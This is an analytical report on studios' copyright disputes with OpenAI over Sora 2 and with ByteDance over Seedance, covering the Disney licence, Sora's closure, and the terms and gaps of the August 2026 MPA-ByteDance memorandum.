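Disney wrote to OpenAI within days of Sora 2's launch. According to CNBC's source, Disney told OpenAI that it had not authorised Sora to copy, distribute or publicly show its characters, and that it did not have to opt out to keep its rights. Warner Bros. Discovery also said publicly that copyright owners "do not need to 'opt out' to prevent infringing uses" (Lee and Masunaga, *Hollywood-AI battle heats up, as OpenAI and studios clash over copyrights*).

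The studios were right about the general rule, because US copyright law has no general exception for companies that offer to stop when asked. OpenAI could still have claimed fair use, but that defence wouldn't have depended on whether a studio had opted out.

The MPA (2025) issued its statement on 6 October. Charles Rivkin said that infringing videos had "proliferated on OpenAI's service and across social media" and that OpenAI, rather than the copyright owners, was responsible for preventing them. He called for "immediate and decisive action".

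Talent agencies were angrier. TheWrap's *CAA Takes Hard Line Against OpenAI's Sora* quotes the agency CAA asking whether OpenAI believed it could "just steal" creative work. United Talent Agency called Sora's use of its clients' property "exploitation, not innovation", and the agency WME told OpenAI that all WME clients were opting out. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA warned that an opt-out rule for copyright "threatens the economic foundation of our entire industry".

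Some of the agents' anger was about how OpenAI had treated them before the launch. They told *The Hollywood Reporter* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised some agencies that their clients' likenesses would be opt-in, while telling others that they would have to opt out. Two sources told Lee and Masunaga much the same. OpenAI disputed this and said it had always meant to give actors control. The launch-day rules support OpenAI's account of what it released, but they don't show what it had told the agencies earlier.

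### The move towards opt-in

OpenAI changed course three days after the launch. In a 3 October blog post, *Sora update #1*, Altman promised copyright owners "more granular control over generation of characters", similar to the opt-in rule for likeness. Owners could specify how people used their characters, "including not at all". He also planned to share some of Sora's revenue with owners who allowed their characters to appear, but he had no formula yet.

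The MPA's statement can't have caused this change, because it came three days later. Axios' *Disney sends cease-and-desist to Google, alleging copyright infringement* (2025) attributes the change to a backlash in Hollywood, which was then mostly private objections, such as Disney's, and bad publicity. Rivkin quoted the word "soon" from Altman's post, so he had read it.

An opt-in is harder to build than an opt-out because the filter has to recognise every protected character whose owner has not agreed, including ones that nobody at the company has heard of, rather than only those on a list supplied by owners. Altman warned that some "edge cases" would get through. Lee and Masunaga report that by the following week, OpenAI said it was blocking well-known characters and had reviewers removing videos that broke its new policy. In practice, a little-known animator probably still had to rely on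 an opt-out.

Few owners seem to have accepted Altman's invitation at first. In mid-October, the copyright lawyer Glenn Pudelka said early signs suggested "they are not opting in", according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Sora 2 Copyright Calculations Highlight New Role for Agencies as Risk Whisperers*. Owners had little reason to hurry, because the new rule already kept their best-known characters out of Sora and OpenAI had not yet said how much it would pay.

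Altman's post had singled out Japan for its "remarkable creative output", but Japanese companies still objected. On 27 October, CODA (2025), a Japanese association that fights piracy abroad, wrote to OpenAI on behalf of its members, asking it not to train on their works without permission and to respond sincerely to their complaints about Sora's videos. CODA argued that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance and has no system that lets a company escape liability by inviting objections afterwards.

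CODA worded its complaint to fit Japan's permissive rules on AI training. It argued that copying works for training may infringe copyright if the model then produces specific works or something similar. CODA inferred from Sora's videos that OpenAI had trained on Japanese content. The American studios later drew the same kind of inference about Seedance, and it is equally weak in both cases.

### The agreement on actors' likenesses

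OpenAI's opt-in rule for faces didn't always work. Users made videos of Bryan Cranston without his consent, and he reported this to SAG-AFTRA. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that one was a selfie video of him with a synthetic Michael Jackson.

On 20 October, OpenAI, Cranston, the union, CAA, UTA and the Association of Talent Agents issued a joint statement. Less than two weeks earlier, CAA had asked whether OpenAI thought it could steal the work of the agency's clients. In the statement, reproduced by SAG-AFTRA (2025), OpenAI expressed regret for these "unintentional generations", and the signatories accepted that the company had required opt-in for voice and likeness from the start. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* adds that OpenAI committed to work with the union and agencies on stronger guardrails. The signatories also backed the NO FAKES bill on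 digital replicas, according to NPR (2025).

The statement was easier to agree on than a deal about characters would have been, because both sides already accepted that actors should have to consent and only had to discuss how well the software enforced that requirement. WME, which had pulled all its clients from Sora, did not sign the statement.

Dead celebrities had less protection because the safeguard relied on people recording themselves reading numbers. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. until his daughter Bernice complained and OpenAI paused them in October. AP (2026) reports that the company also cracked down on videos of Michael Jackson and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers, but only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union.

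### Disney's deal with OpenAI

On 11 December 2025, Disney announced that it would become Sora's first major licensing partner. The three-year licence was to cover more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars*, along with their costumes, props, vehicles and settings. Fans would be able to use them in Sora videos and in still images made with ChatGPT, starting in early 2026. Disney also planned to stream a selection of the videos on Disney+.

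The licence excluded actors' faces and voices, so Disney limited it to "animated, masked and creature characters". Yoda qualified as a creature and Darth Vader as a masked character, but both without their actors' voices. Han Solo was included only as an animated or illustrated figure, so Disney did not have to license Harrison Ford's face.

Whether OpenAI could train on Disney's films is less clear. A radio station, 92.9 The Wave, reported that the deal prohibited it. Disney's announcement doesn't mention training, and refers to the rights of content owners only "in relation to the outputs of models".

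Disney also planned to use OpenAI's software and to invest $1 billion in the company in return for shares and *warrants*, which are rights to buy more shares at a set price. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI was to pay for the licence entirely in warrants. Disney could therefore have earned a great deal or very little from licensing its characters, depending on OpenAI's value.

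Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, thought AI video would grow with or without the company. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Bob Iger says Disney’s $1 billion deal with OpenAI is an ‘opportunity’*, quotes Iger as saying he would rather participate than end up "essentially being disrupted by it". In TheWrap's *Bob Iger Insists $1 Billion OpenAI Deal Is Not a Threat*, Iger also said the videos would last only 30 seconds, so nobody would make films with them. The deal was exclusive for only one of its three years, according to TechCrunch's *Disney’s OpenAI deal is exclusive for just one year* (2025). After that, Disney could sell similar licences to OpenAI's competitors.

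### The end of Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora. The app and website shut down on 26 April, and the company scheduled developers' access to end on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

Copyright doesn't seem to have been the main reason OpenAI discontinued Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) explains that Sora used a lot of computing power, which was scarce at every leading AI company. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI wanted to put its resources into more profitable investments. It was turning towards coding tools and corporate customers, and kept Sora's researchers to work on simulating the physical world for robots.

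Disney and OpenAI staff met on a Monday evening to work on a Sora project, and Disney's team learned 30 minutes after the meeting that OpenAI was closing Sora, according to BusinessWorld's *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney*. A person familiar with the matter called it "a big rug-pull". Disney said publicly that it respected OpenAI's decision and would keep working with AI platforms that respected intellectual property.

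Disney and OpenAI then wound down the partnership. They had never finalised the deal, and no money had changed hands, according to The Express Tribune's *Disney’s $1B OpenAI deal ends as Sora shuts down* (2026). 404 Media's *Disney’s OpenAI Sora Disaster Shows AI Will Not Save Hollywood* notes that fans never got to make anything with Disney's characters.

The collapse of Disney's deal with OpenAI weakens it as evidence of a market for licensed clips, because a court estimating Disney's lost fees would find an unfinished agreement with no cash fee. CapCut widened the foreign release of Seedance 2.0 on 25 March, the day after OpenAI announced that it would close Sora.

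### The two reactions compared

| | Sora 2 | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first MPA statement | Six days | Same day, five days after the limited test began |
| Wording of that statement | Infringing videos "have proliferated"; OpenAI must take "immediate and decisive action" | The service "has engaged in unauthorized use" on "a massive scale"; ByteDance must "immediately cease" |
| Known letters | A private letter from Disney; a written request from CODA in Japan | Cease-and-desist letters from Disney, Paramount, Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix, Sony and the MPA |
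| Developer's first answer | After three days: more control for owners and a share of revenue | After three days: stronger safeguards, without details |
| Guardrails at launch | Opt-out for characters; opt-in for likeness, with a live check | Ban on uploading realistic people; weak protection for characters |
| Licences | Disney, announced after 72 days but never finalised | None announced before the August agreement |
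| Studio lawsuits | Apparently none | Apparently none |
| Outcome | OpenAI closed Sora, mainly for business reasons | ByteDance kept selling the model and signed a memorandum of understanding with the MPA |

The MPA changed its accusation as well as its tone. In October, Rivkin complained that infringing videos had spread on OpenAI's service and asked the company to fix the problem. In February, he accused Seedance itself of using the works without permission, which treats the developer rather than users as the infringer, and told ByteDance to stop.

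Disney's reaction changed less than that of the other studios. It objected privately to OpenAI within about five days of Sora 2's launch and wrote to ByteDance one day after Seedance 2.0's. Press reports on the OpenAI letter relied on an anonymous source, but Axios obtained the ByteDance letter and could quote its accusation of a "virtual smash-and-grab". Much of the difference between the two episodes came from the other studios and the MPA, which had written no known letters to OpenAI.

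### Why was the reaction to Seedance stronger?

Seedance's better video quality may explain part of the difference. It ranked well above Sora 2 Pro on Arena, and No Film School's *MPA Calls out Seedance 2.0 for Its Unauthorized Use of Copyrighted Works* (2026) described its videos as "on another level in terms of copyright infringement" compared with Sora's. Quality helps explain why a screenwriter feared for his profession after watching a video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. It explains the lawyers' letters less well, because a crude video of SpongeBob can infringe copyright too. Sora users had made a video of him cooking illicit drugs, and Paramount is not known to have sent OpenAI a letter about it.

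Missing guardrails explain less of the difference than the studios implied in their letters. OpenAI protected living people better than ByteDance did, but famous characters appeared widely after both launches. OpenAI had also announced in advance that it would use characters unless their owners objected, and ByteDance is not known to have said anything as explicit about using other people's property. If guardrails were the reason, the studios should have been at least as harsh with OpenAI.

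Both companies responded three days after launch, but OpenAI's Sam Altman conceded the main point, that owners should decide whether their characters appear, and offered them money. ByteDance promised unspecified improvements. This difference is a good explanation for the letters sent after ByteDance's promise, but not for Disney's and Paramount's, which came before ByteDance had said anything.

Chinese ownership probably contributed to the difference. Rivkin called Seedance a "Chinese AI service" in his first sentence, but he didn't mention OpenAI's nationality in October. Axios, reporting the MPA's letter, asserted that Chinese models "have less regard for copyrighted material" than American ones, although OpenAI's opt-out policy is a counterexample. Hollywood also had practical reasons to treat a Chinese company differently. Disney could buy shares in OpenAI and become its customer, but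 a billion-dollar stake in ByteDance would have been politically difficult so soon after Congress had forced the company to give up control of TikTok in the United States.

But Disney has been just as tough on American companies. It sent a cease-and-desist letter to the chatbot company Character.AI in September 2025, and Iger later said Character.AI had corrected the problem soon afterwards. In December, Disney accused Google of infringement on a "massive scale", the same phrase the MPA used about ByteDance two months later. TheWrap's *Disney Sends Cease and Desist Letter to Google Alleging Copyright Infringement* quotes Disney's claim that Google was "intentionally amplifying the scope of its infringement" by offering its AI through so many channels. Disney and Universal also sued an American company, Midjourney, before they sued the Chinese company MiniMax.

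Disney's letter to Google supports another explanation, that studios send letters when talks fail. According to heise online's *Generative AI*, Iger said that discussions with Google had produced no results, so Disney sent the letter. News of it broke on 11 December, the day Disney announced its deal with OpenAI. Google replied that it had a long and mutually beneficial relationship with Disney, and pointed to tools such as Content ID, which finds copies of registered works on YouTube. Those tools leave much of the work to the copyright owner, as OpenAI's opt-out had.

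OpenAI had courted the studios in 2024, so they already had contacts there. But Newcomer reports that just before Sora 2, the company held hardly any meetings and "tersely" informed studios of the policy. The prospect of a deal afterwards seems to have mattered more. Legal experts told Lee and Masunaga that Hollywood's protests might be a strategy to push OpenAI into buying licences, and two months later Disney had an agreement. No comparable deal with ByteDance was in sight in February, and Disney would have found it hard to offer one because it had promised OpenAI a year of exclusivity.

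The planned licence also gave Disney something to protect. Disney expected fans to start making videos with its characters on Sora in early 2026, the same time Seedance began producing such videos without permission. OpenAI, which had agreed to follow Disney's rules, would have had reason to complain if a competitor could ignore them. This applies only to Disney, though. Netflix threatened immediate litigation without any such licence.

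The studios' experience with Sora 2 best explains the MPA's speed. In October, the studios disappointed talent agencies with what The A.V. Club calls a "relatively meek response". By February, the studios had watched clips spread around the world within days, and had seen Character.AI and Google each act after receiving a letter. OpenAI's launch also closely fits the pattern Warner's Wayne Smith described to ByteDance, of infringing first and adding safeguards later. The evidence is circumstantial, but this explanation would account for why the MPA issued a statement on the day Seedance 2.0 launched, before it could have known how ByteDance would respond.

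The two launches alone can't show which explanation is right, because Seedance 2.0 was more capable than Sora 2, came from a Chinese company, was released later and came with vaguer promises. Other cases help a little. Disney has threatened or sued Midjourney, Character.AI and Google, so a company doesn't have to be Chinese to face legal action from Disney. Kling is also Chinese, but the MPA had sent no cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company before ByteDance, which suggests that being Chinese isn't enough to provoke the whole industry. A more useful comparison would be with an American company that released an equally capable model with weak guardrails after February 2026.

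The number of letters is also an unreliable measure of how angry the studios were. Such letters are private unless someone leaks them, and a studio that wants to pressure a company has more reason to leak one than a studio that hopes to sell it a licence. Netflix, Sony or Paramount may have written to OpenAI in October 2025 without the letters becoming public.

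## What did the Motion Picture Association and ByteDance agree in August 2026?

The MPA and ByteDance agreed to keep strong guardrails on ByteDance's video and image models and to continue improving those guardrails together. They announced this memorandum of understanding (MOU) on 17 August 2026 but did not release its text. Their announcement doesn't mention payment, licences, training data or the studios' past claims. By then ByteDance had launched two new models, Seedance 2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro, which the announcement presents as better protected than the ones the MPA complained about in February.

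### What the two sides announced

The announcement, as Piracy Monitor reproduces it, describes the MOU as "a shared framework to maintain strong guardrails" on models such as Seedance and Seedream. The MOU covers the models as offered by TikTok, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, CapCut and Dreamina, "among others". According to MLex's *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property* (2026), the main commitment is to keep cooperating on protecting films and television as the technology develops.

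The word "maintain" suggests that ByteDance had done much of the work before the MOU was signed. The announcement also says the MOU formalised the progress of recent months. It traces the talks to the MPA's February letter, which concerned both Seedance 2.0 and an image model, Seedream 5.0 Lite.

Charles Rivkin, the MPA's chief executive, called copyright "a cornerstone of the film and television industry". He described months of "constructive engagement with ByteDance to implement meaningful guardrails on Seedance and Seedream". This was a considerable change from February, when he accused the company of launching its service without meaningful safeguards. He still wanted to "further fortify those guardrails", which suggests he didn't think they were good enough yet.

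John Rogovin, ByteDance's general counsel, thanked the MPA and its members and said that "responsible innovation in AI goes hand in hand with meaningful protections for rightsholders". He called the MOU "an important framework for continued collaboration as the technology evolves". In their statements, Rogovin didn't concede that ByteDance had infringed anything, and Rivkin didn't withdraw the accusation.

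The list leaves out Doubao and Jimeng, which are used in China, and the cloud services Volcano Engine and BytePlus. "Among others" may include all four, especially since the two sides promised to protect creative content "in markets worldwide". But the announcement doesn't show whether the MOU covers outside companies' access, which Netflix had asked ByteDance to cut off. The joint venture's place on the list doesn't mean that it signed anything.

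Nothing in the announcement gives ByteDance permission to use the studios' works, though some early coverage gave that impression. *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* (Knapp, 2026) described a framework for how the models "can pull from existing film and TV properties", which sounds like permission. The headline *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs* (Chen, 2026) is more accurate, although ByteDance had started restricting the models months earlier.

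### Was it the first such agreement?

The *Los Angeles Times* called the deal the MPA's "first AI truce", according to the headline that Piracy Monitor lists. The announcement doesn't describe it as the first, but that seems plausible because the MPA had sent its first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company only in February, so it had few earlier disputes of this kind to settle.

Before this agreement, Lionsgate had made a deal with Runway in 2024, and Disney had announced a licence with OpenAI eight months earlier, although Disney and OpenAI never finalised it. The Chinese news site ifeng described the agreement as Hollywood's first intellectual property truce with an AI company, which is true only if "Hollywood" means the trade body. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* more carefully calls ByteDance "one of the first" major AI video developers to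 reach a formal understanding with Hollywood instead of fighting it in court.

### What they did not publish

The announcement leaves out most of what a lawyer would want to know. Coverage over the following days filled in very little of it.

| Question | What was known by late August |
|---|---|
| What does the text say? | The two sides announced the MOU without publishing it |
| Is it legally binding? | Not disclosed |
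| How will anyone measure compliance? | No published targets, error rates or outside audits |
| Does ByteDance pay, or get a licence? | Neither side announced a payment or a licence |
| Did the studios give up past claims? | Neither side announced a release |
| Does it restrict training data? | The announcement doesn't mention training |
| What happens if ByteDance breaks it? | Neither side announced a penalty or a way to resolve disputes |

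Two days after the announcement, TechNode reported that the MPA's web page on responsible innovation credits ByteDance with taking the association's feedback and adding new guardrails. This is the closest thing to an answer on whether ByteDance is complying. The guardrails were probably already in the summer's models, since ByteDance could hardly have built new ones in two days. The MPA's endorsement has some value because the association would have had reason to complain if nothing had changed. But it doesn't measure compliance, and the MPA now has an interest in showing that its agreement works.

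A memorandum may or may not be binding. American courts generally look at whether the parties meant to be bound and whether the terms are definite enough to enforce. A promise to block a list of named characters would be much easier to enforce than a promise to maintain "strong" guardrails, which would require a judge to decide what counts as strong.

In a 2002 case over the proposed sale of a Baskin-Robbins factory, a California appeals court held that a company can be liable for breaking an agreement to negotiate, but only for what the other side lost by relying on it. If the MOU is that kind of agreement and California law governs it, the MPA could recover little more than its expenses if ByteDance stopped negotiating.

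The studios can probably still sue ByteDance over alleged past infringement. Only the owner of a copyright can sue over it or give up the right to sue. Disney owns *Star Wars*, for example, so the MPA could have given up Disney's claims over it only if Disney had authorised it to. Unless the studios made private promises to ByteDance as part of the deal, they can still sue within the usual three years.

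The MOU's apparent lack of payment is less surprising. The MPA's members compete to license their films, and they would risk breaking antitrust law if they agreed on a common price through their trade body. Any licence for Seedance would more likely come from an individual studio, as OpenAI's did from Disney. The lack of a fee is therefore weak evidence that the studios have stopped wanting one.

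The Chinese technology site IT168 reports that, under the MOU, the two sides will try to prevent infringement in training as well as in outputs, and will make it clearer how films can be licensed. The announcement supports neither point, so they may be the writer's expectations. The article acknowledges that it is still unclear what any authorisation would cover, how supervision would work and how disputes would be handled.

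### What changed in Seedance 2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro

ByteDance showed Seedance 2.5 in June (The Next Web, *ByteDance unveils Seedance 2.5, a 30-second native 4K AI video model*) and launched it on 31 July. The model makes clips of up to 30 seconds, twice the previous limit. According to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), a user can upload 30 images, ten videos and ten audio clips as references for a single generation, while Seedance 2.0 accepted 15 references in total.

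Users can also extend a clip several times, keeping the same characters and setting, to make a video lasting several minutes. They can edit a moment by giving its timestamp, without regenerating the whole video. Better support for green-screen footage and *clay renders*, plain 3D models without colour or texture, lets film-makers plan the movement first and add the appearance later.

Several of these improvements make it harder for guardrails to block copyrighted material. A user could upload a character's helmet in one picture and cape in another, so that neither picture looks much like Darth Vader. A clay render has no costume for an upload filter to recognise. A user could also apply the choreography of a famous fight from a reference video to new characters. A check on the finished video could still catch Vader, but it would have twice as many frames to examine in a 30-second clip and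 would have to run again after every extension or edit.

The new features also matter for the studios' arguments about market harm, because a longer video that used a studio's characters without permission could compete more directly with what the studio sells. A 30-second clip is as long as many television advertisements, and a video of several minutes is longer than a trailer.

Seedream 5.0 Pro makes still images. Users can edit a picture by circling an area or drawing an arrow, and can separate its elements into layers to move and resize them. The model is better at writing text in more than ten languages. It makes sense for the MOU to cover both models, because a picture from Seedream can serve as a reference image in Seedance. If only the video model had guardrails, a user could still make a still image of a copyrighted character in Seedream and animate it elsewhere.

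CapCut lists "technologies designed to block the unauthorized generation of intellectual property" among the protections for both models, and says monitoring, user reports and "direct collaboration with rightsholders" support them. CapCut published this 17 days before the MPA and ByteDance announced the MOU. It doesn't explain how the blocking works or how it differs from the filters ByteDance added to Seedance 2.0 in the spring.

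That difference matters most in the United States, where CapCut subscribers had Seedance 2.0 but the July launch of Seedance 2.5 excluded them. If the new protections are filters that run before and after the model, ByteDance could use them with both versions. If they depend on how ByteDance trained Seedance 2.5, they would not apply to Americans using Seedance 2.0.

The research that Deadline reported in August is some outside evidence that the protections work, and it fits with the MPA's change of tone that month. It is weaker evidence that they cover little-known characters, because ByteDance probably started with those whose owners had sent it letters.

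Other reviewers focused more on quality. TMTPost tested the model two days after its launch and found, in *Seedance2.5来了，字节能打败自己吗？*, that the videos were longer and steadier but still weak on details. *Seedance 2.5来了，但行业真的准备好了吗？*, also from TMTPost, compares using the model to drawing cards, a common Chinese joke about generating a clip repeatedly until a good one appears. Repeated attempts also make it easier to get past a filter.

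### A real gain, or a retreat?

The best argument for the deal is that the studios got something quickly, and none of them had to sue. The MPA announced the deal 178 days after sending its letter. By then, Disney and Universal's lawsuit against Midjourney was 14 months old and the case against MiniMax was 11 months old, and neither had produced a ruling on whether the company infringed.

An agreement can also cover more countries than an American judgment. If "markets worldwide" includes China, ByteDance has promised to cooperate where an American injunction would have almost no effect. The Next Web calls the deal "a notable win" for Hollywood and expects the MPA to present it to other AI companies as a model. ByteDance benefits too, because it can now tell customers and politicians that its most prominent critic is working with it.

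The deal seems to leave out half of the studios' complaint. The MPA's February letter objected to the model's training as well as its outputs, but neither side mentioned training in August. The Next Web argues that the deal answers the complaint about outputs "far more than" the one about training, and calls it "a truce, not a settlement". It also points out that ByteDance could quietly loosen its guardrails, which it has never described in public.

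This criticism is mostly right, but the studios have not entirely dropped the training claim. Disney, Universal and the former Warner Bros. Discovery are still pursuing such claims against Midjourney and MiniMax. The claim against ByteDance was also the hardest to win in an American court if the company trained Seedance in China. The MPA may have taken what it could get soonest and left the rest for later.

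Waiting still has drawbacks for the studios. ByteDance keeps whatever its models learned from their films and can use it to build the next version. If a studio later sued over clips made after August, ByteDance could also quote Rivkin's praise for its "meaningful guardrails" to argue that it had not infringed wilfully, though the praise would help it much less with the clips from February.

Output filtering is harder than The Next Web suggests when it calls filters "the easy part", because filters must catch characters that users don't name in their prompts without also blocking innocent requests. If the new filters do this well, the studios gained more than critics acknowledge.

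Chinese coverage focused more on the cooperation than on the accusations. DoNews carried ByteDance's statement that the MOU was an important step for protecting intellectual property in generative AI. Its short report quoted Rivkin on the importance of copyright but left out his remarks about guardrails and didn't mention the February letter. IT168 called the deal a rare agreement between a whole industry and an AI company, and said it showed that both sides preferred cooperation to lawsuits over individual cases. That may be true of this dispute, but several MPA members were suing two other AI companies at the time.

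### Who is outside the agreement

The announcement names only the MPA and ByteDance as parties. Lionsgate and most independent film-makers aren't MPA members. They may benefit if ByteDance's filters happen to detect their characters, but they aren't part of the talks and would have to report problems themselves. The same is true of Nintendo and the Japanese publishers whose anime characters appeared in early Seedance clips.

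The actors' union SAG-AFTRA sided with the studios in February, but the MOU is between a studio association and a technology company, and the announcement doesn't mention faces or voices. CapCut separately bans the unauthorised use of a person's likeness. An actor who finds a fake video of themselves therefore has to rely on that policy or on state law, rather than on anything the MPA is known to have negotiated.

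The deal doesn't bind ByteDance's competitors. If Seedance refuses to generate videos of Spider-Man, a determined user can try Kling or a model that runs on a home computer. ByteDance may lose some customers by keeping its promise, so it has a reason to want the MPA to press its rivals too.

The MOU also doesn't obviously apply to models that make only sound, because the announcement covers "video and image models". A character's voice can be as recognisable as a costume, and on 1 December TechNode listed the launch of Seed Audio 1.5, a ByteDance audio model that accepts video references.

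### From August to December

ByteDance kept expanding its video business after the agreement. TMTPost reported that by 20 August it was testing Seedance Studio, a platform where users can plan a film, generate and revise shots, and produce the finished film. This could give ByteDance more chances to notice infringement, because it would see a whole project rather than a single prompt. It would also involve the company more closely in what its customers make.

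On 30 November, the film-maker Junie Lau posted that Seedance 3.0 would come out in late December. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) relays this from Chinese media and notes that ByteDance has not announced a date or what the model can do. The timing is plausible because version 2.5 came out five and a half months after 2.0, and late December would be almost five months after 2.5.

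Seedance 3.0 would be the first full new version since the agreement. In February, ByteDance strengthened its guardrails only after it had launched and received complaints. With the new version, the MPA's members could test on the first day whether it generates their best-known characters from names, descriptions or uploaded pictures, and compare the results with Seedance 2.5. It would also be telling if ByteDance offered the new model to Americans.
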